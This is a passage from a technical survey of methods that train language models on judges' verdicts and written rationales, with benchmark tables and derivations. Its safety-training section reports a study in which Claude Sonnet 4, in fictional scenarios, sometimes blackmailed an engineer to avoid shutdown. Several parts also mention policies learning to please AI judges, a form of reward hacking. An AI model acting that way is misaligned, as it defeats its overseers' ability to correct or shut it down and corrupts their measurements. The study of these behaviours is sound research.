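Multiplying each accepted response's term by $q(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the current policy, gives a tighter bound. Qin and Springenberg call this importance-weighted SFT. Once the policy pulls right two thirds of the time, right pulls have a weight of 4/3 and left pulls a weight of 2/3. The 2:1 ratio in the data then acts like 4:1, as if the policy had collected a second round of data. The information about failures comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, under which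 left pulls were half of all pulls. They produced only a third of the payouts, so some of them must have failed.

Each weight is a product over all tokens in a response, so for long texts it can become very large or close to zero, and training then depends on a few responses. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights by clipping or smoothing them, which also loosens the bound again.

They also suggest keeping some of the information that a single threshold loses by setting several thresholds and including a response once for each one it reaches. With thresholds of 5, 7 and 9, the bread data would contain H three times, G twice, and E and F once each. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm completes a series of tasks, this raised the score from 45.6 with ordinary filtered SFT to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. On locomotion tasks, both changes helped when the data was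 of mixed quality but made almost no difference when it all came from expert policies.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. With importance weights, the model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, and 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 60.6%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference there is three problems. The weights also differed from those in the derivation, because the teacher's probabilities were not available and the starting model stood in for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the gain is real, it may come from emphasizing solutions the policy can already imitate easily rather than from a tighter bound.

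### Whether to learn from a strong model's answers or its judgements

Papers use the term "filtered SFT" both when the policy writes the responses and when a stronger teacher does. When the policy writes them, the judge is the only source of new information, and training can only make the policy do more reliably what it already does sometimes. If none of its responses pass, there is nothing to train on. When a teacher writes them, the responses can contain facts and methods that the policy has never produced, and the judge only removes the teacher's mistakes. A gain from SFT on a teacher's answers is therefore not evidence that filtering works as well as RL.

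In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model is more useful for writing training answers or for judging answers. The usual recipe at the time was SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, followed by training on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. They compared this with SFT on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, then repeated the comparison with Claude in place of GPT-4 and with several base models.

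Training on GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT alone. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers matched or beat that two-stage training for every base model, and adding GPT-4's preferences afterward brought no significant further gain. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the preference stage had mostly been making up for GPT-3.5 being a weak teacher. They also note that asking a model to compare two long answers can cost more than asking it to write one.

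This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse response. One response in each pair came from the GPT-3.5 teacher (or whichever model had supplied the SFT data) and the other from the fine-tuned policy. The policy never received scores on new responses as it improved, so the experiment did not test on-policy RL. The judge, GPT-4, was also the final evaluator, which should have favoured the policies trained on its preferences, though GPT-4 may also prefer answers that resemble its own.

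Later work makes a stronger case for RL on some tasks. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) ask why RL with a reward model learned from preference data often beats training directly on that data, even though the reward model can't contain more information than the data and sampling from the policy adds none. The explanation they find best supported is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A simple checker takes little data to learn, and RL then has to consider only the policies that do well by that checker. This concerns learned reward models, but it suggests that a ready-made judge should be more useful than a teacher when the judge can recognize better answers than any available model can write. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, and for ordinary chat instructions it could probably write answers about as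 good as those it preferred.

Gunjal and colleagues' results on medical conversations fit this account, since SFT on expert answers did much worse than RL with rubrics. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) reports a case where SFT and RL worked much better together than alone. The model was trained to ask questions that reveal hidden disagreement between people who are working together. Its F1 was 28.0% before training. RL alone barely improved on this, SFT alone reached at most 38.1%, and SFT on filtered data followed by RL reached 51.8%. Filtering made the SFT model a better starting point for RL but worse on its own. Without RL, it reached only 26.6% because it found few of the disagreements, though its precision was fairly high.

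### Filtering and RL with the same judges

A fair comparison of filtered fine-tuning and RL would use the same judge, policy and prompts for both. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *VerifyBench*, using four of the same judges in both kinds of training. VerifyBench tests judges that are given a reference answer. It has 2,000 responses to reasoning problems, half of them correct, with labels from at least two human annotators.

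| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | Reward and filter |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | Reward and filter |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | Reward and filter |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.1% | Filter |
| math-verify (fixed rules, no language model) | 67.0% | Reward and filter |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | Reward |

Yan and colleagues used RL with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. Training with the two most accurate judges clearly improved results on three mathematics benchmarks, while training with weak judges sometimes left the policy worse than before. For filtering, a specialist mathematics model wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and each judge selected the ones it labeled correct. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the selected solutions for one epoch. Training on gpt-oss-20b's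 selections gave better results on three benchmarks than training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's.

Judge accuracy therefore mattered for both filtering and RL, at least across gaps this wide. Plesner and colleagues found a weaker link between accuracy and results when the judges were closer in accuracy. But the VerifyBench runs can't show whether a poor judge does more harm to filtering or to RL, because the two sets of runs differed in their policies, their problems and the writers of the responses.

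Who wrote the solutions matters especially when the judge is used as a filter. Suppose a judge is right 73% of the time, on correct and incorrect solutions alike. If 90% of the solutions are correct, about 96% of those it accepts are correct. If only 30% are correct, the share among accepted solutions is about 54%. A weak judge may therefore look adequate when it filters a specialist's solutions but be a poor filter for a policy that is often wrong. On-policy filtering is closer to the second case early in training, and repeated rounds can then amplify the judge's errors.

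The accuracies in the table also depend on the reference answers. Without them, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 81.1% to 62.1%. Judges of open-ended writing usually have no reference answer.

### Deliberative alignment

Developers can also use the same judge first as a filter and then as a source of rewards. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this approach for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI wanted to teach the models the text of its safety rules so that they could reason about the rules without having them in the prompt.

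OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. Given safety-related prompts and the relevant rules, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model, also given the rules, filtered these examples. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and ran SFT on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to recall and apply the rules. In the RL stage, the same reward model scored new responses.

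The SFT examples are written by a model with extra information in its prompt, rather than by a stronger teacher. Without that information, the model might rarely write such reasoning. Because the examples don't come from the unaided policy, training on them isn't equal to a policy-gradient step, but it can teach behaviour that RL might take a long time to find by trial and error. OpenAI says the SFT stage gives the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning", which RL then makes more effective.

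GPT-5 was trained with a later version of the method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). As before, a reasoning model that has the safety rules removes examples with unsafe answers. The examples now teach the model being trained that, besides complying or refusing, it can give general guidance that leaves out dangerous details. They also teach it to offer a safe alternative when it refuses.

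The RL reward changed as well. One reward model rates how safe a response is and another how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

A very helpful answer ($h = 0.9$) with a borderline violation ($s = 0.5$) gets a reward of 0.45. A refusal that suggests a useful alternative might get 0.6, with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. A serious violation gets 0, however helpful it is. An accept/reject filter can remove the serious violation, but it can favor the refusal over the borderline answer only if its threshold falls between their scores. Both reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer, so the reward does not depend directly on the written reasoning, which was part of the target in the SFT stage.

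In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made answers safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on other prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Yuan and colleagues changed both the SFT examples and the RL reward, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the filtered data from that of the reward.

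## Training the policy to predict the rationale or to answer under it

A developer can also train on the text of the rationale, either as the target or as part of the prompt. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $c$ for the rationale, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{condition}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c),$$

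averaged over the training data. Ordinary SFT on responses has the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which contains no rationale.

In the bread example, rationale prediction trains the policy to write the complaint about response B's invented citation. Conditioning trains the policy to write response B, including the invented citation, when given the question and that complaint. This limits the harm, because the policy learns to write bad responses only when the prompt contains criticism, and once the policy is in use, its prompt contains a favourable rationale instead.

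### Learning to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested rationale prediction without RL. They sampled 50,000 questions with answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two thirds mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a detailed critique of each answer and judged about 56% of them correct. They then trained three models with 7 billion parameters to predict the critiques. At test time, each model received only a question and answered it without writing a critique first.

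Each baseline was an SFT run on 50,000 answers. These came from the original collection, from the answers GPT-4o had judged correct, or from GPT-4o itself. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
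| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The fairest comparison is with SFT on GPT-4o's answers, because GPT-4o also wrote the critiques. Training on critiques scored 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points higher. The critiques' greater length explains little of this difference, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when Wang and colleagues used only critiques about as long as ordinary SFT answers. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than SFT on GPT-4o's answers.

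The critiques also didn't have to be flawless. Of 50 checked by hand, about 20% had faults, such as missed errors or objections to correct steps. More surprisingly, mixing 50,000 good worked solutions into the critique data lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 54.8%, and using them in a separate training stage lowered it to 51.6%.

Training took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 1,152 for SimpleRL, an open replication of the RL behind DeepSeek-R1. The two models had nearly the same average on five benchmarks (50.2% and 50.9%). The 8 hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used for the critiques. Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its accuracy on MATH-500, which overlaps with one of the six benchmarks. They did this for every method, so it probably affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

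### Adding rationale prediction to reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues add rationale prediction to RL and call the result feedback modelling. Their policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and their judge is the much larger Qwen3-235B. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The judge works through each response and writes a critique of under 200 words, with concrete hints and a final verdict of correct or incorrect. The policy then reads its response and the critique and tries again, normally only if the first attempt fell short. Both attempts receive rewards, from a mechanical check if the task has one and otherwise from a language model.

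The objective adds a prediction term to the reward:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward over both attempts, and $\lambda = 0.2$ sets the weight of the prediction. The second term trains only on the tokens of the rationale, so it doesn't directly make any response more or less probable.

The closest baseline is GRPO with two attempts, which shows the policy the same critiques before its second attempt and lacks only the prediction term. For the results in the table, every policy answers once without seeing a critique. Puzzle and mathematics results are in percent, and writing scores run from 1 to 10.

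| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (routes through a grid) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
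| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (mixed writing tasks) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.39 |

The prediction term more than doubled accuracy on two of the puzzles. On Binary Matrix, nearly all of the gain came from the second attempt. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 4.4 and 5.8 points, and the evidence on writing is mixed. The policy trained on LitBench stories, and its advantage nearly disappeared on WritingBench, which covers other kinds of writing and uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Feedback Descent, a method that rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, also reached 8.25 on LitBench.

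Policies trained with the prediction term also used critiques better. When they could read the judge's critique and try again, they reached 77.1% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 69.2% for two-attempt GRPO. Both were trained on DAPO problems.

The policy can also critique its own answer when no judge is available. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Its answers improved before levelling off, and the gains were larger when it had been trained with the prediction term. Wang and colleagues had found that their models did worse with self-critique than when they answered directly, because they overlooked real errors and objected to correct solutions. The results may differ because Song and colleagues' policy had been trained on critiques of its own responses and on revising those responses.

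### Why predicting criticism might improve answers

A language model uses the same weights to criticise an answer and to write one, so what it learns from one task can help with the other. In Shortest Path, for example, the policy must find a route through a grid with obstacles or state that none exists. Under ordinary GRPO, it got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid, so its score of 38.5% is presumably the share of grids without a route. GRPO can't learn from a group of identical wrong answers, but the critiques pointed out specific moves that the policy had wrongly ruled out. To predict such a critique, the policy has to represent which cells are open, and it needs the same information to find a route.

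Song and colleagues support this idea with a theory of early training. Rewards provide little information while successes are rare, and even the successes may change the network's internal representation in only a few directions. Rationales are available for failures too. Suppose the policy trains on rationales alone for $T$ steps, and let $\Pi$ pick out the directions in which rewards barely move the representation weights $w$. The expected squared movement in those directions is

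$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Pi(w_T - w_0) \rVert^2 = \rho^2\lambda^2\Big(T\,\operatorname{tr}(\Pi C \Pi) + T^2\,\lVert \Pi m \rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the step size, $m$ is the average gradient from a rationale and $C$ is the covariance of those gradients. The $T^2$ term is a steady push, which exists if the judge's rationales differ systematically from the ones the policy would predict. The $T$ term is a random walk caused by variation between rationales.

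The result depends on strong simplifications: all responses come from the initial policy, the gradients keep their initial form, and the policy is a softmax model with a fixed output layer. The theory also assumes, rather than proves, that rationales provide a signal in the directions that rewards miss. Random comments would also contribute to the $T$ term, so movement in these directions does not imply improvement, and Song and colleagues say they do not prove any gain in reward. The theory makes it plausible that training on rationales can change parts of the network that training on rewards does not, but the evidence that this helps is experimental.

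### Conditioning as a reweighting of the starting model

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, developed conditioning into a method that they call the feedback-conditional policy. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the starting model, and let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the judge writes rationale $c$ about response $y$. By Bayes' rule, the responses that received a given rationale have the distribution

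$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}.$$

This is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by the chance that the judge would give it that rationale, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the model writes each of the eight bread responses with probability 1/8, and the developer wants the rationale "clear, correct and well sourced". If the judge would write this about G with probability 0.4, H with 0.3, C with 0.1 and never about the rest, the new probabilities are 50% for G, 37.5% for H and 12.5% for C.

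A developer can't sample from this distribution directly, because the judge comments only on finished responses. But given enough data, minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{condition}}$ on the starting model's responses and the judge's rationales leads to the same distribution, without requiring the value of $p$. Luo and colleagues show that the distribution also solves an RL problem with $\log p(c \mid x, y)$ as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1 towards the starting model.

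If the judge only ever writes "correct" or "incorrect", conditioning on "correct" gives the starting model's distribution restricted to correct responses, which is also the target of filtered fine-tuning. Conditioning can therefore improve on filtered fine-tuning only if the rationales contain more than a verdict, or if the policy learns something useful from the responses that a filter would discard.

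The formula also covers only rationales that the judge writes. If none of the starting model's responses earns unqualified praise, the formula doesn't define what the policy should do when the prompt contains such praise. Luo and colleagues hope that the policy will combine what it has learned from mixed rationales, much as an image generator can draw a surfing banana after training on pictures of bananas and of surfers. That may happen, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

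Online rounds bring the data closer to what the developer wants. In each round, the policy answers under a favourable rationale, the judge writes a new rationale for that response, and the policy trains on the response under the new rationale. If the policy wrote B when the prompt contained praise, B enters the data with the complaint about its citation. Responses that do earn the praise become more common with each round, as in repeated filtering. In the example, a second round would raise G from 50% to 62% and cut C from 12.5% to 4%.

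### Results for the conditional policy

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. For each response, the judge wrote rationales and a score in a single output, so GRPO and the conditional policy learned from the same judgements. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Filtered SFT | 30.4% |
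| Conditioning, offline | 28.8% |
| Conditioning, then online rounds | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Filtered SFT, then GRPO | 37.1% |
| Rationale prediction | 9.1% |

Offline, conditioning gained about half as much as filtering. With online rounds, it roughly matched GRPO. The 0.3-point difference between them is smaller than the 0.67 points by which a single problem on either AIME benchmark moves the average. The conditional policy scored 5 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 5.8 points lower on AIME 2025. It also received lower scores from the judge than GRPO did at similar accuracy, which is relevant to reward hacking.

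Luo and colleagues used verifiers, scores and data filtering to some extent in their experiment, although they describe the method as free of all three. For the offline data, they kept only problems that the starting model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. They also used the judge's scores to pick the favourable rationales. They did not, however, turn scores into rewards or remove all incorrect responses.

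The policy learned to adjust its responses to the rationale in its prompt. After offline training, its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% under a fully positive rationale and 17.1% under a fully negative one. Under a rationale citing superfluous code as a flaw, 74.3% of its responses contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive one. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the rationale.

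Training on bad responses therefore doesn't necessarily make the good ones worse. But compared with the starting model's 63.8% on MATH500, the negative rationale lowered the score by 46.7 points, while the positive one raised it by only 4.7. We would expect this difference from reweighting, which can easily make a model's failures more frequent but can't add solutions that the model never writes.

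### Detailed targets, honest conditions

Rationale prediction was the worst method in Luo and colleagues' comparison, scoring 9.1%, far below the untrained model. But Wang and colleagues used it to improve the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.4% to 48.6% on a somewhat different set of benchmarks. The most obvious difference is the text the model learned to write. Wang and colleagues used critiques from GPT-4o that discussed each solution in detail, while Luo and colleagues used brief, general remarks from GPT-5-nano, such as "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound". Luo and colleagues blame the coarseness of these remarks for the poor result.

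A model that learns to write vague rationales gets no practice in mathematics, and may start to produce short verdicts when it should be solving a problem. With conditioning, the rationale is only part of the prompt and the target is still a full solution, so a vague rationale provides less information but doesn't replace the mathematics.

The two studies don't settle the question, because neither trained a conditional policy on GPT-4o's detailed critiques. They also tested the models differently. Before any training, Wang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 49.8% on MATH, while Luo and colleagues measured it at 63.8% on MATH500, a sample of the same problems. The gain Wang and colleagues report may therefore come partly from better-formatted answers rather than better mathematics.

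On this evidence, a rationale used as a target needs enough detail to be worth imitating, though it can contain some errors. Feedback modelling may need less detail, because RL still trains the policy to answer. But Song and colleagues also used specific critiques and didn't test the method with vague ones.

A rationale used as a condition can be vaguer, but it must describe the response truthfully. If the judge praises C and overlooks its unreadable order, the policy learns to write responses like C when its prompt contains praise. Truthful but casual comments work fairly well. In one set of runs, Luo and colleagues replaced the judge's reviewer-style rationales with remarks like an ordinary user's, and accuracy fell only from 35.3% to 32.8%. As Tayal and colleagues note, conditioning keeps the whole rationale. But a remark like "correct and clear" contains little more information than a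 score.

### Reasons and behaviour in safety training

AI companies have also tested whether training on reasons as well as behaviour helps. The reasons in these tests are usually the model's own explanations of its behaviour rather than a judge's comments on it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and used a judge to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well. SFT on these transcripts reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%, a small effect given how closely the training data resembled the test scenarios.

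They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged qualities such as honesty and respect for human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The judge again kept only good behaviour, but the assistant discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. But the extra instruction may also have changed other things, such as the tone of the responses and how cautious they were.

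Anthropic tested "model spec midtraining", in which a model trains on material about a specification of its intended values before fine-tuning. Anthropic then fine-tuned two models with different specifications on the same demonstrations of cheese preferences, and each went on to express the values of its own specification in unrelated areas such as art and transport. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the material had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because having the two appear together was not enough.

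Training without explanations can also generalize broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. This improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

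Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from a dataset in which the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced the rate of harmful actions to about 1%, the same reduction as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. Claude wrote a first response to each request, then reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have, and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers trained on the first responses instead, the rate was 19%.

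## Using the rationale to correct the answer, then training on the correction

A judge's rationale can guide a rewrite, just as Claude's constitution guided the rewrite of its advice. In the simplest method, the policy revises its response using the rationale, and the developer runs SFT on the revision as if it were the first answer to the original prompt.

The revision has to read like a first answer. If the new version of bread response D opened with an apology for forgetting the fridge, SFT would teach the policy to apologise for mistakes the user never saw. Song and colleagues therefore instruct the policy not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt.

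Revision also gives the developer more to train on than filtering does. A filter with a threshold of 7 discards B, C and D, but revising them with good rationales could turn all three into usable targets. This matters most on prompts where none of the policy's responses pass the filter.

### From human feedback to Constitutional AI

Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 experiment used this method with human feedback. The model wrote several revisions of each summary, and the researchers kept the one whose embedding was closest to that of the feedback. In a larger 2023 study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, they instead used a language model to judge whether each revision had incorporated the feedback. Results improved with more feedback, and training on revisions worked better than training on human-written summaries. The best results came from adding human comparisons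 as a second kind of feedback. A model fine-tuned on revisions wrote many summaries, and a reward model trained on the comparisons chose among them. Evaluators liked the chosen summaries about as much as human-written ones.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers. In the RL stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of responses, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and on human preferences about helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward.

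Crowdworkers found the model from the revision stage less harmful than a model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both. After RL from AI preferences, the model was less harmful than all three. Anthropic still kept the revision stage because it shortens the RL stage, which can start from a model that already writes mostly harmless answers.

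Many of the written critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised their answers about as well without writing a critique first. The same model wrote both the answers and the critiques, so a critique may have added little to what the model could already infer from the principle.

### Weighting revisions against first attempts

SFT on revisions treats every target as equally good. In the setup used for rationale prediction, Song and colleagues also tested RLTF-SD, which weights each revision by its score minus the average score of the *first* attempts in its group. If $y'_i$ is a revision with score $r'_i$, and $r_j$ are the scores of the first attempts, the update follows

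$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(r'_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x).$$

The prompt $x$ contains no rationale, so the gradient changes what the policy writes without one. Training also includes ordinary RL on both attempts, with a coefficient of 0.1.

Suppose that two of eight first attempts are correct, and then seven of the eight revisions. The weights depend on the baseline.

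| Baseline | Correct revision | Failed revision | Correct revision, if all eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (filtered fine-tuning) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the revisions | 0.125 | -0.875 | 0 |
| Average of the first attempts | 0.75 | -0.25 | 0.75 |

GRPO would normally use the average of the revisions. But if all revisions in a group have the same score, every weight is then zero. When each of $N$ revisions succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

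$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

With a success rate of $p = 0.95$ and $N = 8$, about 66% of groups give no update. At $p = 0.99$, about 92% give none. The policy therefore learns less from the rationales as they become more effective. If the baseline is instead the average of the first attempts, the updates fade out only when the policy's unaided answers are already correct.

The policy writes the revisions with the rationale in its prompt but trains on them without it. An exact policy gradient would multiply each weight by the ratio of the revision's probability without the rationale to its probability with it. This ratio is unusable for long responses. On problems from AIME 2024, its logarithm had an average size of about 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Song and colleagues tried clipping the ratio, but training remained unstable, so they omit the ratio. Their proof that the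 first-attempt baseline adds no bias assumes that the ratio is present, so it doesn't cover the method they use, and the support for that method comes from experiments.

The table compares the single-answer results for weighted revisions with those given earlier for rationale prediction and the better of the two GRPO baselines. Puzzle and mathematics results are in percent, and writing scores run from 1 to 10.

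| Task | GRPO | Rationale prediction | Weighted revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 88.0 | 80.2 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 90.5 | 83.0 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.6 | 56.7 | 54.8 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 57.8 | 63.6 | 59.8 |
| LitBench | 6.83 | 8.40 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.39 | 6.71 |

Weighted revisions beat GRPO on every task, though only by about 2 points in mathematics. They did better than rationale prediction on writing but worse on most other tasks. Language models graded all of the writing, and the policy had trained on a language model's judgments of its stories, so some of the gain on LitBench may come from learning to write what such judges score highly. The lead over GRPO was about 2 points on LitBench but only 0.4 on WritingBench.

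On Knights and Knaves and in mathematics, SFT on only the correct revisions did worse than even the version whose baseline is the average of the revisions, although that version learns nothing from many groups. This supports Song and colleagues' view that failed revisions are worth learning from.

Some of the improvement over GRPO may be ordinary distillation from a stronger model. The judge has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the policy, and its critiques sometimes contain the answer. In published examples, a Shortest Path critique lists every cell on the correct route, and a DeepMath critique gives the correct sum. The baseline of GRPO with two attempts doesn't rule out this explanation, because it shows the policy the same critiques but never trains it to give the revised answer without them.

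A revision with the right answer can also be a poor training example. In one Knights and Knaves case, the revision proposes a truth table, a contradiction test and a process of elimination, carries out none of them, and then states the right answer. The reward depends only on that answer, so training makes the model more likely to give this empty reasoning as its first response.

### Re-rating the original response

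The policy can also learn from feedback without writing a revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the policy the feedback and have it re-rate each token of the response that it has already written. Their method, SDPO, uses two copies of the policy. One sees only the prompt and the response so far. The other, the informed copy, also sees the feedback $f$. At each position, training moves the first copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the informed copy:

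$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\operatorname{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ treats the informed copy's probabilities as fixed. Without it, training could reduce the loss by making the informed copy ignore the feedback.

The gradient of this loss has the same form as a policy gradient, with a different advantage. For response $i$, position $t$ and a possible next token $v$, the two advantages are

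$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G), \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives every token of bread response B an advantage of -1. Under SDPO, a token's advantage depends on how the complaint about the citation changes its probability. If the probability of the first word of the invented title falls from 0.30 to 0.03, that word's advantage is -2.30. If the probability of a word in the accurate explanation of starch rises from 0.50 to 0.52, its advantage is 0.04. SDPO therefore penalizes the citation and hardly changes the rest of the response.

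Hübotter and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-8B. The model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The copy of the model that saw this feedback gave a much lower probability to the part of the code that included n, even though it had not seen a corrected version.

Re-rating needs only one more pass through the network, which is much faster than generating a second response. But the informed copy must change slowly. When it always used the policy's latest weights, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a copy frozen at the start, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two kinds of gradually updated copy.

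The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. SFT on correct solutions written by the informed copy, which is close to the simple revision method, reached 42.7%. Training feedback came from a random half of the tests used in the final evaluation. Training and evaluation therefore used the same problems, so these results provide little evidence about performance on new ones.

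SDPO also depends on the policy's ability to use feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### From program errors to a judge's prose

Most of the feedback in these experiments consisted of runtime errors rather than a judge's opinions. A typical message reported a division by zero, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. Such a message is always true, whereas a judge's complaint may be wrong or vague.

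If any response in the group had solved the problem, the informed copy's prompt also included that solution. With only the program's output as feedback, SDPO reached 39.9% after 60 training steps, slightly below GRPO's final 41.2%. With only the policy's own correct solutions, it reached 42.6%, and with both, 48.3%. Much of the gain therefore depended on solutions that had passed tests. For open-ended writing, a developer could use the highest-scoring response instead, but its quality would depend on the judge.

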